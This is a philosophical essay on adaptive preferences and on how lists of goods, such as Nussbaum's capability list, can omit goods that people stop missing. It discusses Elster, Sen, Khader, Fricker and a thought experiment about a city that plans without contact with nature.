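# Adaptive preferences and the goods a list leaves out

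## Lists of goods and the problem of goods no one misses

People who make decisions for others often work from a list. A health ministry or a development agency needs some statement of what makes a life go well before it can choose where to spend money or tell whether things have improved. Here, a list of goods means a finite statement, used to guide decisions, of the things its writers consider good in themselves for people. Health and friendship might appear on it, but money normally would not, since people want money for what it buys.

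The best-known philosophical example comes from the capability approach, developed by the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. A capability is a real opportunity to do or be something of value. In Sen's example, a person who is fasting and a person who is starving both go without food, but only the one who is fasting could eat. In *Creating Capabilities*, Nussbaum (2011) names ten central capabilities that a decent political order must secure for every citizen, up to a threshold. Bodily health includes nourishment and shelter. Affiliation means being able to live with others and be treated as an equal. The list also includes play and control over one's environment, which covers taking part in politics. A government cannot make up for a shortage of one capability by supplying more of another.

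Not every human ability belongs on a list of goods. Nussbaum remarks that a child who never learns to whistle "Yankee Doodle Dandy" while standing on her head has suffered no serious loss. Writing a list therefore means judging which abilities are important, and people can get that wrong.

### Why a list may leave something out

An omitted good is something good for people in itself that the list does not contain. Even a short list could in principle be complete, but the people who write it can check it only against their own understanding, and people's understanding has failed before. As Nussbaum points out, for many centuries people did not see that a woman's right to refuse her husband intercourse was a crucial part of bodily integrity.

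Sen has always declined to draw up a final list. *Human Rights and Capabilities* (Sen, 2005) gives several reasons. One is that what belongs on a list depends on its purpose. The Human Development Index, which Sen helped to design and the United Nations uses to compare countries, rests on a very short list because the designers had to calculate it from available statistics. Circumstances also change. When India became independent in 1947, planners could reasonably concentrate on elementary education and basic health, and not worry much about whether everyone could communicate across the country. Once the internet had spread, access to it became an important capability. Understanding can also improve even when circumstances stay the same. Sen credits feminist economists with bringing out freedoms that earlier writers had recognised dimly or not at all, such as freedom from fixed family roles.

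India's planners in 1947 passed over something that mattered little at the time. The feminist case is troubling because economists who overlooked the burden of fixed family roles left out a good that people already lacked.

A defender of lists can reply that broad wording solves much of this. Nussbaum keeps her entries abstract so that each country can fill them in, and internet access would fit easily under affiliation or control over one's environment. Broad wording probably does prevent some omissions, but someone still has to notice that an entry covers a particular good and then find money for it. People can therefore still miss a good when they interpret the list.

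### Repair by discussion

The usual remedy is deliberative revision, in which the people who live under the list amend it through discussion. Sen and Nussbaum both rely on it, although they disagree about how much to write down beforehand. Sen objects to any canonical list that theorists settle without public reasoning. He thinks a claim about what matters has to survive open scrutiny, including by people at some distance from the society in question. Nussbaum answers that nobody can say whether a society is just until they know what it owes its citizens. Yet her *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements* (2003) describes the list as "open-ended and subject to ongoing revision".

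Nussbaum's defence of play shows how one can argue for an entry on the list. Many women come home from a job to do all the housework and caregiving. This double day cuts into their employment opportunities, political participation, health and friendships, which are goods already on the list or close to it. Nussbaum adds that play is also part of what makes a life worthwhile, whatever else it leads to. She holds that the quality of such an argument should count for more than the number of its supporters, because existing preferences may be distorted. This gives a good some protection when the majority is indifferent to it, but only if someone thinks to argue for it.

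### A world shaped for an incomplete list

To leave a capability off a final list, Sen observes, is to give it zero weight in every decision. The effect is easy to see in symbols. Suppose planners score each option by

V = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ,

where each g is the amount of a listed good and each w is its weight, a positive number. An omitted good, h, does not enter the sum. Any option that adds the smallest amount to one listed good, and takes nothing from the others, raises V, however much of h it destroys. So h loses every contest for land, money or working hours. The one exception is an h that helps to produce a listed good, and the exception lasts only until somebody finds a cheaper way of producing it.

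After enough decisions guided by an incomplete list of goods, people live in a world shaped to provide the goods on that list. Effort, money and space have gone to those goods, and other things have declined unless they happened to serve a listed one. A government, a large institution, or an AI system with authority over budgets and plans could shape the world this way without having anything against the omitted good.

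The more decisions follow the list, the further the decline goes. Nussbaum's list is a minimum, and she leaves everything else to ordinary politics, where citizens can still vote to fund goods that are not on it. Leaving a good off her list is therefore much milder than giving it a weight of zero.

### Four steps from a lack to an amendment

In Aesop's fable, a hungry fox jumps at some grapes but cannot reach them. He walks off saying that they aren't ripe and that he doesn't need sour grapes.

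People in a world shaped to fit an incomplete list of goods may develop "adaptive preferences", which are preferences shaped by what a person can or cannot have. The philosopher Jon Elster's model for these was the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. People may be worse placed than the fox if they grew up without the omitted good and never had the chance to want it. If they stop wanting the good, or never start, nobody brings it up, and the list stays as it is even though everyone may speak freely and nobody has tricked anyone.

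Sen described something close to this among the very poor. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen’s Capability Approach*, seriously ill people may declare, and believe, that their health is fine, and landless labourers and overworked servants come to terms with their lot because they have to endure it. These examples concern goods that everybody recognises, so a doctor or a surveyor can check the person's report against the facts. There may be no such check for an omitted good, since officials seldom measure what they are not trying to supply. Nussbaum (2014) also claims that the presence of capabilities in a society keeps people from forming pessimistic adaptive preferences and encourages them to hope. The claim that their absence does the reverse would need separate evidence.

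Discussion can repair an omission only if someone feels a lack, identifies what is missing, says so, and persuades others to amend the list. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1981) traces a similar path from injury to legal dispute, in which a person recognizes the injury (naming), holds someone responsible (blaming) and asks that party for a remedy (claiming). Shipyard workers who installed asbestos insulation long took it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years. Asbestosis became an acknowledged disease, and a ground for compensation, only when they stopped taking this for granted.

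The comparison with disputes is inexact, because a grievance requires someone to blame, and there may be no one to blame for a missing good. But according to Felstiner and colleagues, most potential disputes end early, when people do not perceive an experience as an injury, blame nobody for it, or complain only to friends. An institution that learns of omissions through complaints would likewise hear of only a small share of them.

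A person can feel a lack without being able to identify it. Clanchy (2023), in *Whose Hermeneutical Marginalization?*, discusses the case of Carmita Wood, which the philosopher Miranda Fricker made well known. Wood left her job in the physics department at Cornell after a professor repeatedly groped her and forced kisses on her. When she applied for unemployment insurance in 1975, she could tell the investigator only that her reasons were "personal", and he turned her down. She then described what had happened to a women's group, where several students had had similar experiences. While planning a public meeting on the subject, the group came up with the phrase "sexual harassment", and its members knew at once that it was the right name. Wood had never doubted that something was wrong, but she had lacked a concept that would make it plain to a stranger.

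Adaptation can stop the process at the start by removing the feeling that anything is missing. It can also make the lack harder to identify, because fewer people remember the good and the words for it fall out of use. It can keep a person who does identify the lack from persuading others, because they have adapted too. People remain free to speak about the lack, but they may not bother if they expect not to be understood.

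Unlike people who have adapted to a lack, people under a censor may feel it keenly and know exactly what it is, but the authorities stop them from saying so and therefore from persuading anyone. Sen has a good answer to this silence. If a regime forbids open discussion, the fact that people there do not take a right seriously is no argument against the right. That answer does not work for adaptation, where discussion is open and silence looks like agreement.

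Manipulation also differs from adaptation. It means deliberately changing what people want by means that bypass their judgement. Philosophers dispute the definition, and the accounts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) variously stress the bypassing of reason, trickery and pressure. But the everyday examples there all involve someone who sets out to make another person choose differently, and adaptation needs nobody in that role. The entry compares deliberate "nudges" to shoving someone on a crowded subway train. Passengers cannot help bumping into one another, but this does not excuse a man who shoves a rival for a job out of the door. Adaptation to an incomplete list is like the ordinary jostling. Officials who removed a good slowly, because they knew people would then stop missing it, would be doing something much more like the shove. Rules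 against manipulation might catch those officials, but they do not apply when nobody has manipulated anyone.

### Contact with nature, step by step

Nussbaum's list of ten capabilities includes being able to live "in relation to animals, plants, and the world of nature". Suppose a city strikes out that entry and plans by the other nine for sixty years. The planners keep parks where people walk for their health or children need somewhere to play. When gyms and indoor playgrounds can meet those needs on less land, the planners replace the parks with housing and clinics, which serve capabilities still on the list.

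In the early years, a good missing from the list looks easy to restore because people still remember it. A woman who played in the woods as a girl feels their absence and knows what she misses. When she says so at a public meeting, half the people in the room remember the same woods. She can argue for contact with nature much as Nussbaum argues for play, saying that it helps with health and friendship and is also part of a good life in its own right, and the entry goes back on the list.

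Her grandson has never been in a wood. He may feel nothing at all, or he may feel restless and flat and have to find an explanation. Life in the city makes some explanations much easier to reach than others, so he may decide that he needs exercise or company, both of which the city offers. His position is then something like Carmita Wood's, because he has a real problem and the words available to him do not fit it. If he does find the right explanation, perhaps in an old novel, he can speak at the meeting, but he will be asking people who have never missed a tree to give up housing for trees.

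The need for nature may instead run so deep that people who grow up without it stay visibly unhappy until someone traces the cause. Or the grandson may lack nothing, because exercise and company give him everything the woods gave his grandmother. From inside the city, this harmless outcome would look much like the worrying one, in which he lacks something but doesn't miss it. Felstiner and colleagues met the same problem with unperceived injuries, which a researcher can count only by adopting somebody's definition of an injury. An outside figure sometimes helps, though no one has one for the grandson's city. In their hypothetical example, 30 percent of the people exposed to a given level of radiation will develop cancer and only 10 percent know that they are sick, so the researcher can infer that many others are ill without knowing it.

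Philosophical analysis can clarify how an adaptive preference differs from an ordinary change of taste, and so what it would mean for the grandson to have lost something. Researchers can use formal models to work out how quickly people's sense of what is normal must follow a decline for no one to object to the loss. Interviews and surveys reach people who live without some good, but the questions may change the answers. Felstiner and colleagues warn that asking shipyard workers about their symptoms is likely to change what they perceive, and asking people about woods might do the same. Experimenters can take a good away or supply it and watch what people then want, which gives better evidence of cause and effect but cannot easily cover a lifetime. Records across generations cover enough time, but they show what people wrote down or told a researcher, which may not be what they felt. The history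 of institutions and AI systems that pursue a few aims can show whether anyone really shapes a world in this way, and how much of that world falls outside the list.

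## What philosophers mean by adaptive preferences

Aesop's fox wanted the grapes before he decided they were sour, but the grandson in the treeless city never wanted woods. Neither complains about what he lacks. Philosophers disagree about whether a single concept of adaptive preference covers both cases, and the disagreement matters to anyone who hopes to use people's complaints to find out what a list of goods has left out.

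Elster coined the term "adaptive preferences" while working on a problem for utilitarians, who judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants. If somebody kept the fox in the fable away from the grapes, a utilitarian would record no loss, because the fox thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he is convinced that he won't get them. As Elster observes in *Sour Grapes* (1983), this makes it hard to justify keeping the grapes from him by appealing to his preferences.

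### How the fox stops wanting the grapes

Elster's earlier chapter with the same title, *Sour grapes* (1982), explains how such a change comes about. The fox wants grapes he cannot reach, and such a want is hard to live with. He gets relief by coming to think less of the grapes, without deciding to or noticing that he does. Elster connects this process with the psychologist Leon Festinger's work on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their attitudes clash. He adds that the process tends to overshoot, so people may end up wanting less than they could get.

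Much of the chapter distinguishes this process from others that look like it, such as learning. Suppose a farm labourer is reluctant to move to the city, goes anyway, and comes to prefer it. He may have found out what city life is like, or he may have got used to it. Elster would tell which by looking at what the man prefers after he goes back to the farm. If he has learned something, he will still prefer the city, but if he has merely adapted, his taste for country life will return.

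The irreversibility test counts a preference as learned rather than adaptive if people who have tried both conditions do not want to go back. It is easy to apply too loosely. A man who had merely adapted to living in a city would also say, while he lived there, that he didn't want to go back, so asking him there can't show whether his preference is learned or adaptive. Nussbaum uses this looser form of the test. Elster acknowledges that even the strict form is fallible, because an addict's new preference may also be irreversible and people sometimes lose preferences they gained by learning.

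In precommitment, people restrict their options because of a preference they already have, whereas in adaptation the restriction produces the preference. For example, some couples who want to stay together marry partly to make it harder to leave each other on a whim. Elster notes that this precommitment can become adaptation if the couple later want to stay only because they cannot leave.

People can also deliberately try to change what they want. A Stoic or a Buddhist who sees that she is frustrated, and understands why, may train herself to want less. Elster calls this character planning and does not object to it, since she is acting on a considered wish about her own desires.

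Wishful thinking changes what someone believes about a situation, while adaptation changes how much he values it. A man who misses a promotion may tell himself that his superiors fear his ability, which is wishful thinking, or that the top job isn't worth having, which is adaptation. The fox is an awkward case because in La Fontaine's version of the fable he says the grapes are too green, which is a false belief about them. A fox who merely stopped wanting the grapes would not have made that mistake. Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* (2010), locates the fox's irrationality in his belief that the grapes are too green, which he holds without evidence.

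Elster distinguishes adaptation from manipulation. The political theorist Steven Lukes had suggested that the supreme form of power is to give other people the desires you want them to have. Elster doubts that rulers can do this on purpose. In his view, contented subjects are convenient for a ruler, but they adapt because they would find frustration intolerable. This matters for lists because, if he is right, finding out who gains from people's silence will not reveal what caused it.

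### When a want is the person's own

Elster also looks for signs that a want is not adaptive, and the clearest is freedom to do otherwise. If a woman wants to live in a flat above the shops and knows she is equally free to live there or beside a wood, she cannot have talked herself into wanting the flat for lack of an alternative. Her preference may still have some other disreputable source, such as snobbery.

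The range of things a person wants is weaker evidence of whether his preferences are adaptive. Someone who wants many things he cannot have probably doesn't adjust his desires to fit his circumstances. There is more reason to suspect adaptation when people have few options, or when the best life they can imagine happens to be one available to them.

Elster tentatively adds a formal condition. Let S₁ and S₂ be two sets of available options, and let P₁ and P₂ stand for "strictly prefers to" when a person faces each set. If the person's preferences are autonomous, there should be no x and y for which

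x P₁ y and y P₂ x.

A change of circumstances may make someone indifferent between two things, or create a preference where there was none, but it should not reverse a preference. In Elster's example, a free civilian most wants to stay free, and would rather be a prisoner in a concentration camp than a guard. Once inside, he comes to prefer being a guard even to being free, though losing his freedom gave him no reason to think better of guards.

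People sometimes escape adaptation, and may become less happy when they do. *The American Soldier*, a study of the US Army, found more frustration over promotion in the services where the chances of promotion were good. The sociologist Robert Merton attributed this to inflated hopes. Elster suggests instead that once promotion became frequent and depended on general rules, soldiers were released from their adaptive preferences and began to want it. The finding is consistent with both explanations. But if Elster's is even partly right, officials who count complaints will hear least about a good where it is scarcest, and may hear more as they begin to supply it.

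### People who never wanted the good

Many of the women Sen writes about never desired some basic good, because they have always lived without it or have been told that it isn't for people like them. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Nussbaum considers it essential to widen Elster's idea to include such lifelong habituation, since most of the interesting cases about women involve a whole upbringing and a lack of information. But she observes that Sen's idea is also narrower than Elster's. Sen's main examples all concern a central human capability, and he isn't troubled by a man of five feet four who gives up his dream of becoming a basketball star. Although Sen refuses to endorse a list of central capabilities, he seems to rely on an unwritten one when he chooses his cases.

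The basketball player is one of Nussbaum's examples against Elster. Children want to fly like birds, and she once wanted to be the best opera singer in the world. Most people drop such hopes when they see they cannot fulfil them. They don't plan the change as a Stoic would, and they are not free to do otherwise, so by Elster's criteria they have adapted. Yet they are usually better off for it. Nussbaum concludes that Elster cannot distinguish these people from a feudal lord's subjects, who don't aspire to political equality, unless he adds a theory of which goods are central. She considers adaptation deplorable when it leads people not to want what they have a right to have.

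Elster has a possible defence. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, describes a teenager who would most like to compose great music, then to be a philosopher, and then to be a lawyer. She discovers that she lacks the talent to compose and chooses philosophy over law. Her ranking is the same as before, so her preferences have not adapted. Her preference would become adaptive only if she persuaded herself that she would choose philosophy even if she could write great music. Many people who give up on flying or basketball likewise settle for something else and still think that the other life would have been splendid.

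This answers part of Nussbaum's objection, though some people surely do lose the desire itself and are no worse off. It also helps in thinking about omitted goods, because a person who has settled for second best still knows what she would rather have and can say so if asked.

Like Nussbaum, the philosopher Serene Khader ties adaptive preferences to flourishing, but she relies less on a list. A review of her 2011 book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* quotes her three-part definition. The preference must be at odds with a person's basic flourishing. The person must have formed it in conditions that do not favour flourishing. And it must be reasonable to believe that she might change it if she examined it critically and lived in better conditions.

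Khader drops most of what Elster thought essential. In her view an adaptive preference may be conscious and rational, and it need not involve thinking less of what one can't have. She avoids saying that bad conditions cause the preference, because she doesn't want to treat the people who hold it as mere victims. She also deliberately keeps the idea of flourishing vague, so that outsiders and the people concerned can fill it in by deliberating together. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that if a woman is choosing sensibly among bad options, the fault lies in the options, and there seems to be no reason to call her preference adaptive. Enoch's example of the teenager raises the same difficulty.

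### Is there anything wrong with adapting?

Donald Bruckner, the best-known defender of adaptive preferences, thinks many of them are rational. Breakey quotes his test, which counts a preference as rational if the person would endorse it on examining it. How she acquired it doesn't settle whether it is rational. Breakey supports this with the case of Amy, whose parents forced her to practise tennis as a child because they hoped to make a fortune from her. As an adult she is free of them and loves the game. Taking tennis away would harm her, however badly her parents behaved.

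Breakey also thinks that people often have good reason to adapt. Stoics and Epicureans held that unfulfilled wants bring disappointment and worry, and that a wise person who cannot satisfy a want will try to lose it. Elster approved of such adaptation only when it was deliberate. Breakey replies that most adaptation is neither fully deliberate nor fully unconscious, as when somebody burns old photographs after a love affair or tells himself to grow up. He sees no reason to deny that such people are shaping their own goals.

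Enoch describes people whose endorsement of their preferences is part of the problem. He imagines a woman in a highly conservative society who starves herself so that her husband can eat far more than he needs. She approves of this preference, approves of approving of it, and has no wish to rebel. She would pass Bruckner's test, yet she seems less in charge of her life than a woman who had doubts. Enoch holds that adaptive preferences fall short of autonomy when injustice has helped to cause them.

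That explains what is wrong in the starving woman's case, but it may not help with an omitted good, because nobody has clearly wronged the grandson. Bruckner's test doesn't help either. The grandson would reflect on his life in the city using only what he has learned there, so he could examine his indifference to woods as carefully as he liked and still endorse it.

Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, locates the problem in how a preference arises. He objects that Elster treats autonomy as whatever remains after removing suspect desires, and so cannot say what makes those desires suspect. For Colburn, people are autonomous when they decide for themselves what is valuable and live by that decision. Covert influence prevents this. An influence is covert if it could not explain a person's preference once she knew about it. Suppose a cinema flashes advertisements for ice cream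 too briefly for anyone to notice, and the audience comes out wanting some. Those who find out about the advertisements may still want ice cream, but they will need another reason. Similarly, the fox cannot keep thinking the grapes are sour while knowing that he thinks so because they are out of reach.

Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, replies that Colburn's argument doesn't show anything wrong with preferences formed in this way. Even if Colburn is right about the fox, his argument may not apply to the grandson, because the influence on the grandson isn't hidden. A young man can truthfully say, "I don't care about woods because I grew up without them," and still not care.

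Dorsey (2018) is another sceptic, who questions the whole debate in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*. He takes no stand on whether the usual examples are problematic, but argues that if they are, it must be for some reason other than their being adaptive, such as the harm that a preference does.

*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2020) replies that some people who adapt make an error in reasoning. A woman choosing between an economical car and one with an elegant interior might care more about fuel economy because she drives a long way to work. If the economical car sells out, she may sensibly buy the elegant one. But if she then decides that fuel economy never mattered much, she has made a mistake, because her drive is as long as ever. Being unable to get the car is no evidence about its merits. Enoch makes a similar point by comparing adaptation to believing, for money,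 that the number of stars is even. The money may be a good reason to acquire the belief, but it is no evidence that the belief is true.

This reply works well for the woman with the car, who altered the reasons she had, but it doesn't help much with people who never had any such reasons. Dorsey seems closer to the truth about the grandson. If the grandson is badly off, it is because he lacks contact with nature, which would be good for him, and how his tastes formed doesn't make that loss any worse.

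Bruckner, Dorsey and their critics disagree about whether adaptive preferences are defective. But an entirely reasonable preference can still be poor evidence of what a list of goods leaves out. Even if all the defenders of adaptation are right, the list would still go uncorrected, because adaptation makes its omissions harder to discover.

### Two definitions in the treeless city

We can test the definitions on the city that struck contact with nature off Nussbaum's list. The grandmother could have a brother who also played in the woods. He missed them for a year or two after the builders came, and now he says they were only ever mud and midges. By Elster's definition his preference is adaptive, because he wanted the woods, lost them, and came to think less of them without meaning to. We can reach that verdict without knowing whether contact with nature is good for people, so its absence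 from the list makes no difference.

The grandson doesn't fit the definition, because he never wanted woods. Elster's looser signs give some grounds for suspicion, because the grandson has never been free to live near a wood and the best life he can imagine is one the city offers. But they give equal grounds for suspicion about everything else that the city lacks and nobody there wants, such as lessons in whistling "Yankee Doodle Dandy" while upside down. An investigator who had only these signs would have thousands of absences to look into and no way to tell which were important.

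Using Nussbaum's definition with all ten entries on the list, an investigator would correctly judge both men's preferences to be adaptive, because each has come to be content without a central capability. With only nine entries, the same investigator would judge neither preference adaptive. The brother would look like the short man who gave up basketball, and the grandson would look like someone who prefers cities. This is circular, because officials would have to know already that contact with nature is a good in order to discount residents' silence about woods, but they were relying on residents to tell them that it is.

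Nussbaum could answer that her definition refers to what is really good for people, not to what a city council has listed as good. The grandson then has an adaptive preference whether or not anyone realises it. This answer seems correct, and it removes the circularity from the definition. The officials still have a problem, because they can apply the definition only through their own beliefs about what is good, and the city's planning has impoverished those beliefs. Someone could still change their minds with an argument like Nussbaum's for play, if they thought to make it.

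Khader's approach has an advantage here because her idea of flourishing is open, and people fill it in through discussion. Her first condition still requires them to judge that the grandson's preference is at odds with basic flourishing, and most of them grew up as he did. Her third condition is more promising, since it depends partly on what people come to want once their circumstances improve. If the grandson spent a year near a wood and then didn't want to give it up, that would be evidence independent of the list, though someone would first have to suspect that living near a wood was worth trying for a year.

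### Why people may not miss what they lack

Elster's fox and Sen's habituated women fail to complain for different reasons, and there are other reasons too. These reasons need to be distinguished because a method that uncovers one kind of hidden loss may miss another.

People with sour grapes may still want what they cannot have. Breakey suggests that in many of Elster's cases people have worked up a dislike for the thing and dwell on its defects whenever it comes to mind. Once it becomes available, they drop the dislike and admit that they wanted it all along. This would explain why Elster found such preferences so easy to reverse. It also means that a loss of this kind may be detectable, because people seldom bother to criticize something that doesn't interest them. The brother's remarks about mud and midges are some evidence of such a loss.

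Lifelong habituation leaves no such clue. The grandson has nothing against woods, and opening a wood at the end of his street might make no difference until he had spent time there. Neither asking him what he wants nor offering him a choice will reveal the loss.

People who are resigned know what they want but have stopped acting on it. Breakey distinguishes two ways people become resigned. Some learn from experience that nothing they do improves their situation, which psychologists call learned helplessness. Others are taught that their happiness doesn't count, either by constant attacks on their self-esteem or by a moral code. In both cases they still have the want, and they might tell a patient interviewer about it even though they would never mention it at a public meeting.

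People who are powerless over most of their lives become resigned and unhappy rather than content. Breakey takes this as a hint that some control over one's life is a need that no one can adapt away. He suggests, only as a possibility, that the limits of adaptation show which goods are basic. If so, people who lost a basic good would be miserable even if they didn't complain of the loss. But their misery would not reveal which good was missing, and the argument doesn't help with goods whose absence people can adapt to comfortably.

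Going without something may also destroy the capacity to enjoy it. Mill thought that human capacities wither in people who have no chance to use them. The grandson might visit a wood, find it damp, dull and slightly frightening, and want to go home. He would then have tried both conditions, but he would react the same way whether woods had never been any good for him or he had lost the ability to enjoy them. It would therefore be careless to use the irreversibility test to count his reaction as a learned preference for the city. Only a long stay, perhaps with someone to teach him what to look for, could begin to show which explanation was right.

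Finally, a person may feel that something is wrong and have no concept for it. Nussbaum describes Vasanti, an Indian woman who stayed for years with a violent husband. She hated the violence but thought of it as part of a woman's lot, and realized only later that she had rights he was violating. Jayamma, who did heavier work than the men at a brick kiln for less pay, didn't even think the arrangement was bad. Nussbaum concludes that women like Jayamma have to discover both that their situation is bad and that they are entitled to a better one, while Vasanti had to discover only that she was entitled to better.

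Miranda Fricker calls this sort of disadvantage hermeneutical injustice. It occurs when a gap in a society's shared concepts leaves some people unable to understand an important experience or explain it to others, and the gap exists because people like them have had too little say in forming those concepts. Carmita Wood's trouble with the word "personal" is the standard example. Fricker does not count every such gap as an injustice. Someone with an illness that doctors have yet to identify may be just as baffled, but that can be bad luck.

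An omitted good could lack a name for either reason. If the people who valued woods had no say when the planners drew up the list, their grandchildren's confusion is partly an injustice. If everyone in the city forgot about woods, it looks more like bad luck, and it may be harder to put right. Carmita Wood could compare experiences with other women, but the grandson's neighbours grew up without woods too, so talking to them is unlikely to help him unless some come from somewhere else.

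## The argument that revision could fail, tested on Nussbaum's list

The grandson in the treeless city doesn't miss woods, and neither do his neighbours, so nobody asks the planners to put contact with nature back on the list. People might not ask for other omitted goods either, because they don't miss them.

1. A good that is missing from the list declines, because decisions guided by the list take land, money and time away from it.
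2. As the good declines, people's wants and judgements adjust to its absence, until few of them miss it.
3. Discussion adds a good to the list only if enough participants report that it is missing.
4. Therefore discussion does not restore the good.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true and people adjust before they amend the list. But for many goods at least one premise is false.

Some goods hardly depend on planners. Neighbours can sing together in a city with no budget for music. An unlisted good may also survive because it helps produce a listed one, or because voters choose to pay for it.

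People may also fail to adjust. Some wants, such as hunger, persist however long they go unmet. People can also still judge a good worth having after they stop wanting it themselves. Someone who would never go to an opera house may still think that a city ought to have one. If people's wants adjusted but their judgements did not, they could still vote to restore a good for the sake of others.

People sometimes accept an entry without waiting for complaints, because somebody argues well for it, as Nussbaum does for play. Whether revision works also depends on how many reports it requires. One old woman who remembers the woods is enough if a single objector can reopen the list, but she will lose the vote if an amendment needs a majority.

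### When people draw up the list together

In LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns points out that democratic or participatory methods of selecting capabilities may be vulnerable to adaptation. People raised to expect little may leave some capabilities off their list. They tell themselves that these are out of reach, when they could have them, perhaps after some social changes.

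Adaptation can also mislead observers after people have agreed on a list. A woman may have an opportunity but believe that it isn't open to her, or that she shouldn't take it. The capability approach treats adults as people who make their own choices, so an observer is likely to respect her refusal as a free decision. Similarly, if the city opened one small wood as a trial and hardly anyone came, the planners would probably decide that residents had had their chance to use it, and would build there.

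Robeyns doesn't think adaptation is everywhere. She quotes the development economist David Clark, who finds only limited evidence for it, and repeats Khader's warnings about seeing it where it isn't. An outsider may blame a person's psychology for limits that lie in her circumstances, overlook a sensible trade-off, or fail to recognise an unfamiliar way of living well. A visitor from a forested country who diagnosed the whole city with adaptive preferences might be making the last of these mistakes.

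Robeyns recommends that in small projects, someone who suspects adaptation should talk it over with the people concerned. With large data sets, researchers can compare the aspirations of different classes, castes or sexes. These comparisons work when some groups have had a good and others haven't. If rich and poor alike have grown up without woods, comparing their aspirations won't reveal any adaptation, and no one will have reason to suspect it and start a conversation.

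One possible response is to leave the list to philosophers, which *Making Capability Lists* (2011) defends. It argues that Sen's democratic method has to include some philosophical theory anyway, and that philosophers who propose lists don't bypass democracy. Jansson (2016), in *Sen's Perfectionist 'Reason To Value'*, also doubts that Sen's procedure is neutral, because Sen takes deliberation to be valuable without having reached that conclusion by deliberating.

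If Jansson is right, some goods are partly protected from being left off a list. People who rely on discussion must value what it requires, such as freedom to speak and enough education to take part, and they can work out these requirements even if nobody complains. Woods lack this protection, since people can discuss things well without ever having seen a tree. To recognize goods like this, a philosopher needs to hear from other people, and two changes to Nussbaum's list show how much she learned by listening.

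### Property rights

Early versions of Nussbaum's list included little about property. She regarded it as merely a means to other things and folded it into a general capability to lead one's own life. This was partly because she worked in American law schools, where she constantly heard people appeal to property rights to attack the redistribution of wealth, and she came to associate property rights with those attacks.

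In India, Nussbaum found that women cared intensely about being able to own property. They demanded at least the same inheritance rights as men and valued the prospect of acquiring land in their own names. She decided that her thinking had been muddled and gave property rights a much more prominent place on her list. She did not become a libertarian, and she supports the land reform in West Bengal that took second homes from wealthy people.

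This is how deliberative revision ought to work, but it was an easy case because the women still wanted the good that the list left out. Nussbaum's early list had not shaped India, so it cannot have reduced what women owned there. The women had presumably also watched brothers and husbands own land all their lives. The blind spot was Nussbaum's, and her change of mind is good evidence that other people's wants can correct one, but it doesn't show what happens when their wants have changed too.

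### Contact with nature

Nussbaum's first list did not include contact with nature. Scandinavian participants in her project insisted on adding it, saying that for them no life without it could be truly human. On reflection, many of the others agreed, though they hadn't worked the view out as fully. Some participants from South Asia had never thought nature very important and actively disliked animals. They considered the entry a romantic flourish at a time when people were suffering.

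In this case discussion added an omitted good because a minority spoke up for it. Others then recognised something they already half believed, much as Carmita Wood's group had done. But the Scandinavians were attached to nature before the discussion began, and a committee of people from the treeless city would have had no members who were.

Nussbaum still isn't sure that the entry on nature belongs on the list. She sees no international consensus about it, and she observes that people used to nature can get used to living without much of it, and vice versa. She thinks the central capabilities usually work differently. People who have learned to read, for example, don't want to go back to being illiterate. She concludes that we should have less confidence in the entry on nature, although she personally believes it has a place.

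Suppose the city's planners adopted this reasoning. They would see that residents had got used to living without woods, and this would make the planners less confident that contact with nature was a central good. They would then see less reason to restore it, and another generation would grow up used to its absence. The planners would be treating the residents' adaptation as evidence against the value of the woods, even though they had caused that adaptation by cutting the woods down.

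How much the residents' contentment proves depends on how easily people come to live without real goods. Let G be the claim that contact with nature is good for people in itself, and let E be the observation that people who grow up without it don't miss it. By Bayes' theorem,

P(G | E) / P(not-G | E) = [P(E | G) / P(E | not-G)] × [P(G) / P(not-G)].

A planner might start out thinking that G is as likely as not. She is certain that nobody would miss woods if woods had never been good for anyone, so her P(E | not-G) is 1. If people fail to miss only one in five of the real goods they grow up without, her confidence in G should drop from 50 percent to about 17 percent. If they fail to miss nine in ten, it should drop only to about 47 percent. Both rates are invented, but one in five is hard to defend for anyone who takes adaptive preferences seriously. Nussbaum describes villagers who did not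 mind being without clean water until a government programme made them aware of the problem.

She could reply that her observation is narrower: people who have *had* nature get used to losing it, which is stronger evidence than the indifference of people who never had it. That seems right, but literacy is an unfair comparison. A woman who has learned to read usually keeps the ability for life and so never has to get used to losing it, whereas a builder can clear a wood in a week.

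Nussbaum wants a list that citizens of every nation could agree to live by, and such an agreement is unlikely to last unless people want what it guarantees. She can therefore reasonably be less confident that nations will agree about nature. But a planner could easily infer from this that nature does people no good, which is a much less reasonable conclusion.

### Nussbaum's replies

Nussbaum sees the danger that a political system might justify itself by appealing to desires it has produced. Her main reply is that the list rests on an idea of what a life worthy of human dignity requires, not on desire. She tests that idea against moral intuitions and rival theories until her judgements fit together. If people have got used to living without something on the list, she gives no weight to their preference for going without it.

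Nussbaum gives desire an "ancillary" role, meaning it supports the argument without being its foundation. When people from many cultures talk without intimidation and agree on an entry, they may draw attention to something the theorist had neglected. Their agreement also suggests that the list could win lasting support. And asking people what they want is a way of respecting them. If, over a long period, the great majority had not wanted a capability, she thinks there might still be arguments that it was good for them, but one very important political reason for guaranteeing it would be gone.

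So the case for woods need not fail when people stop wanting them. Someone in the city could still argue that human dignity requires contact with nature, but she would have to test the argument against intuitions that had adjusted along with people's wants.

Nussbaum also remarks that we would not have concluded that property rights or the right to seek work were central goods without hearing women say so. This gives desire a larger role than "ancillary" suggests. Desire may do little to justify an entry once somebody has proposed it, but without desire people may never think to propose it.

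Her safeguards do not help much in the city either. She trusts people's judgements more when others respect them as equals, when nobody intimidates them, and when they are secure against desperate want. The residents may meet all these conditions. They fall short only on her requirement that participants come from a wide variety of cultures.

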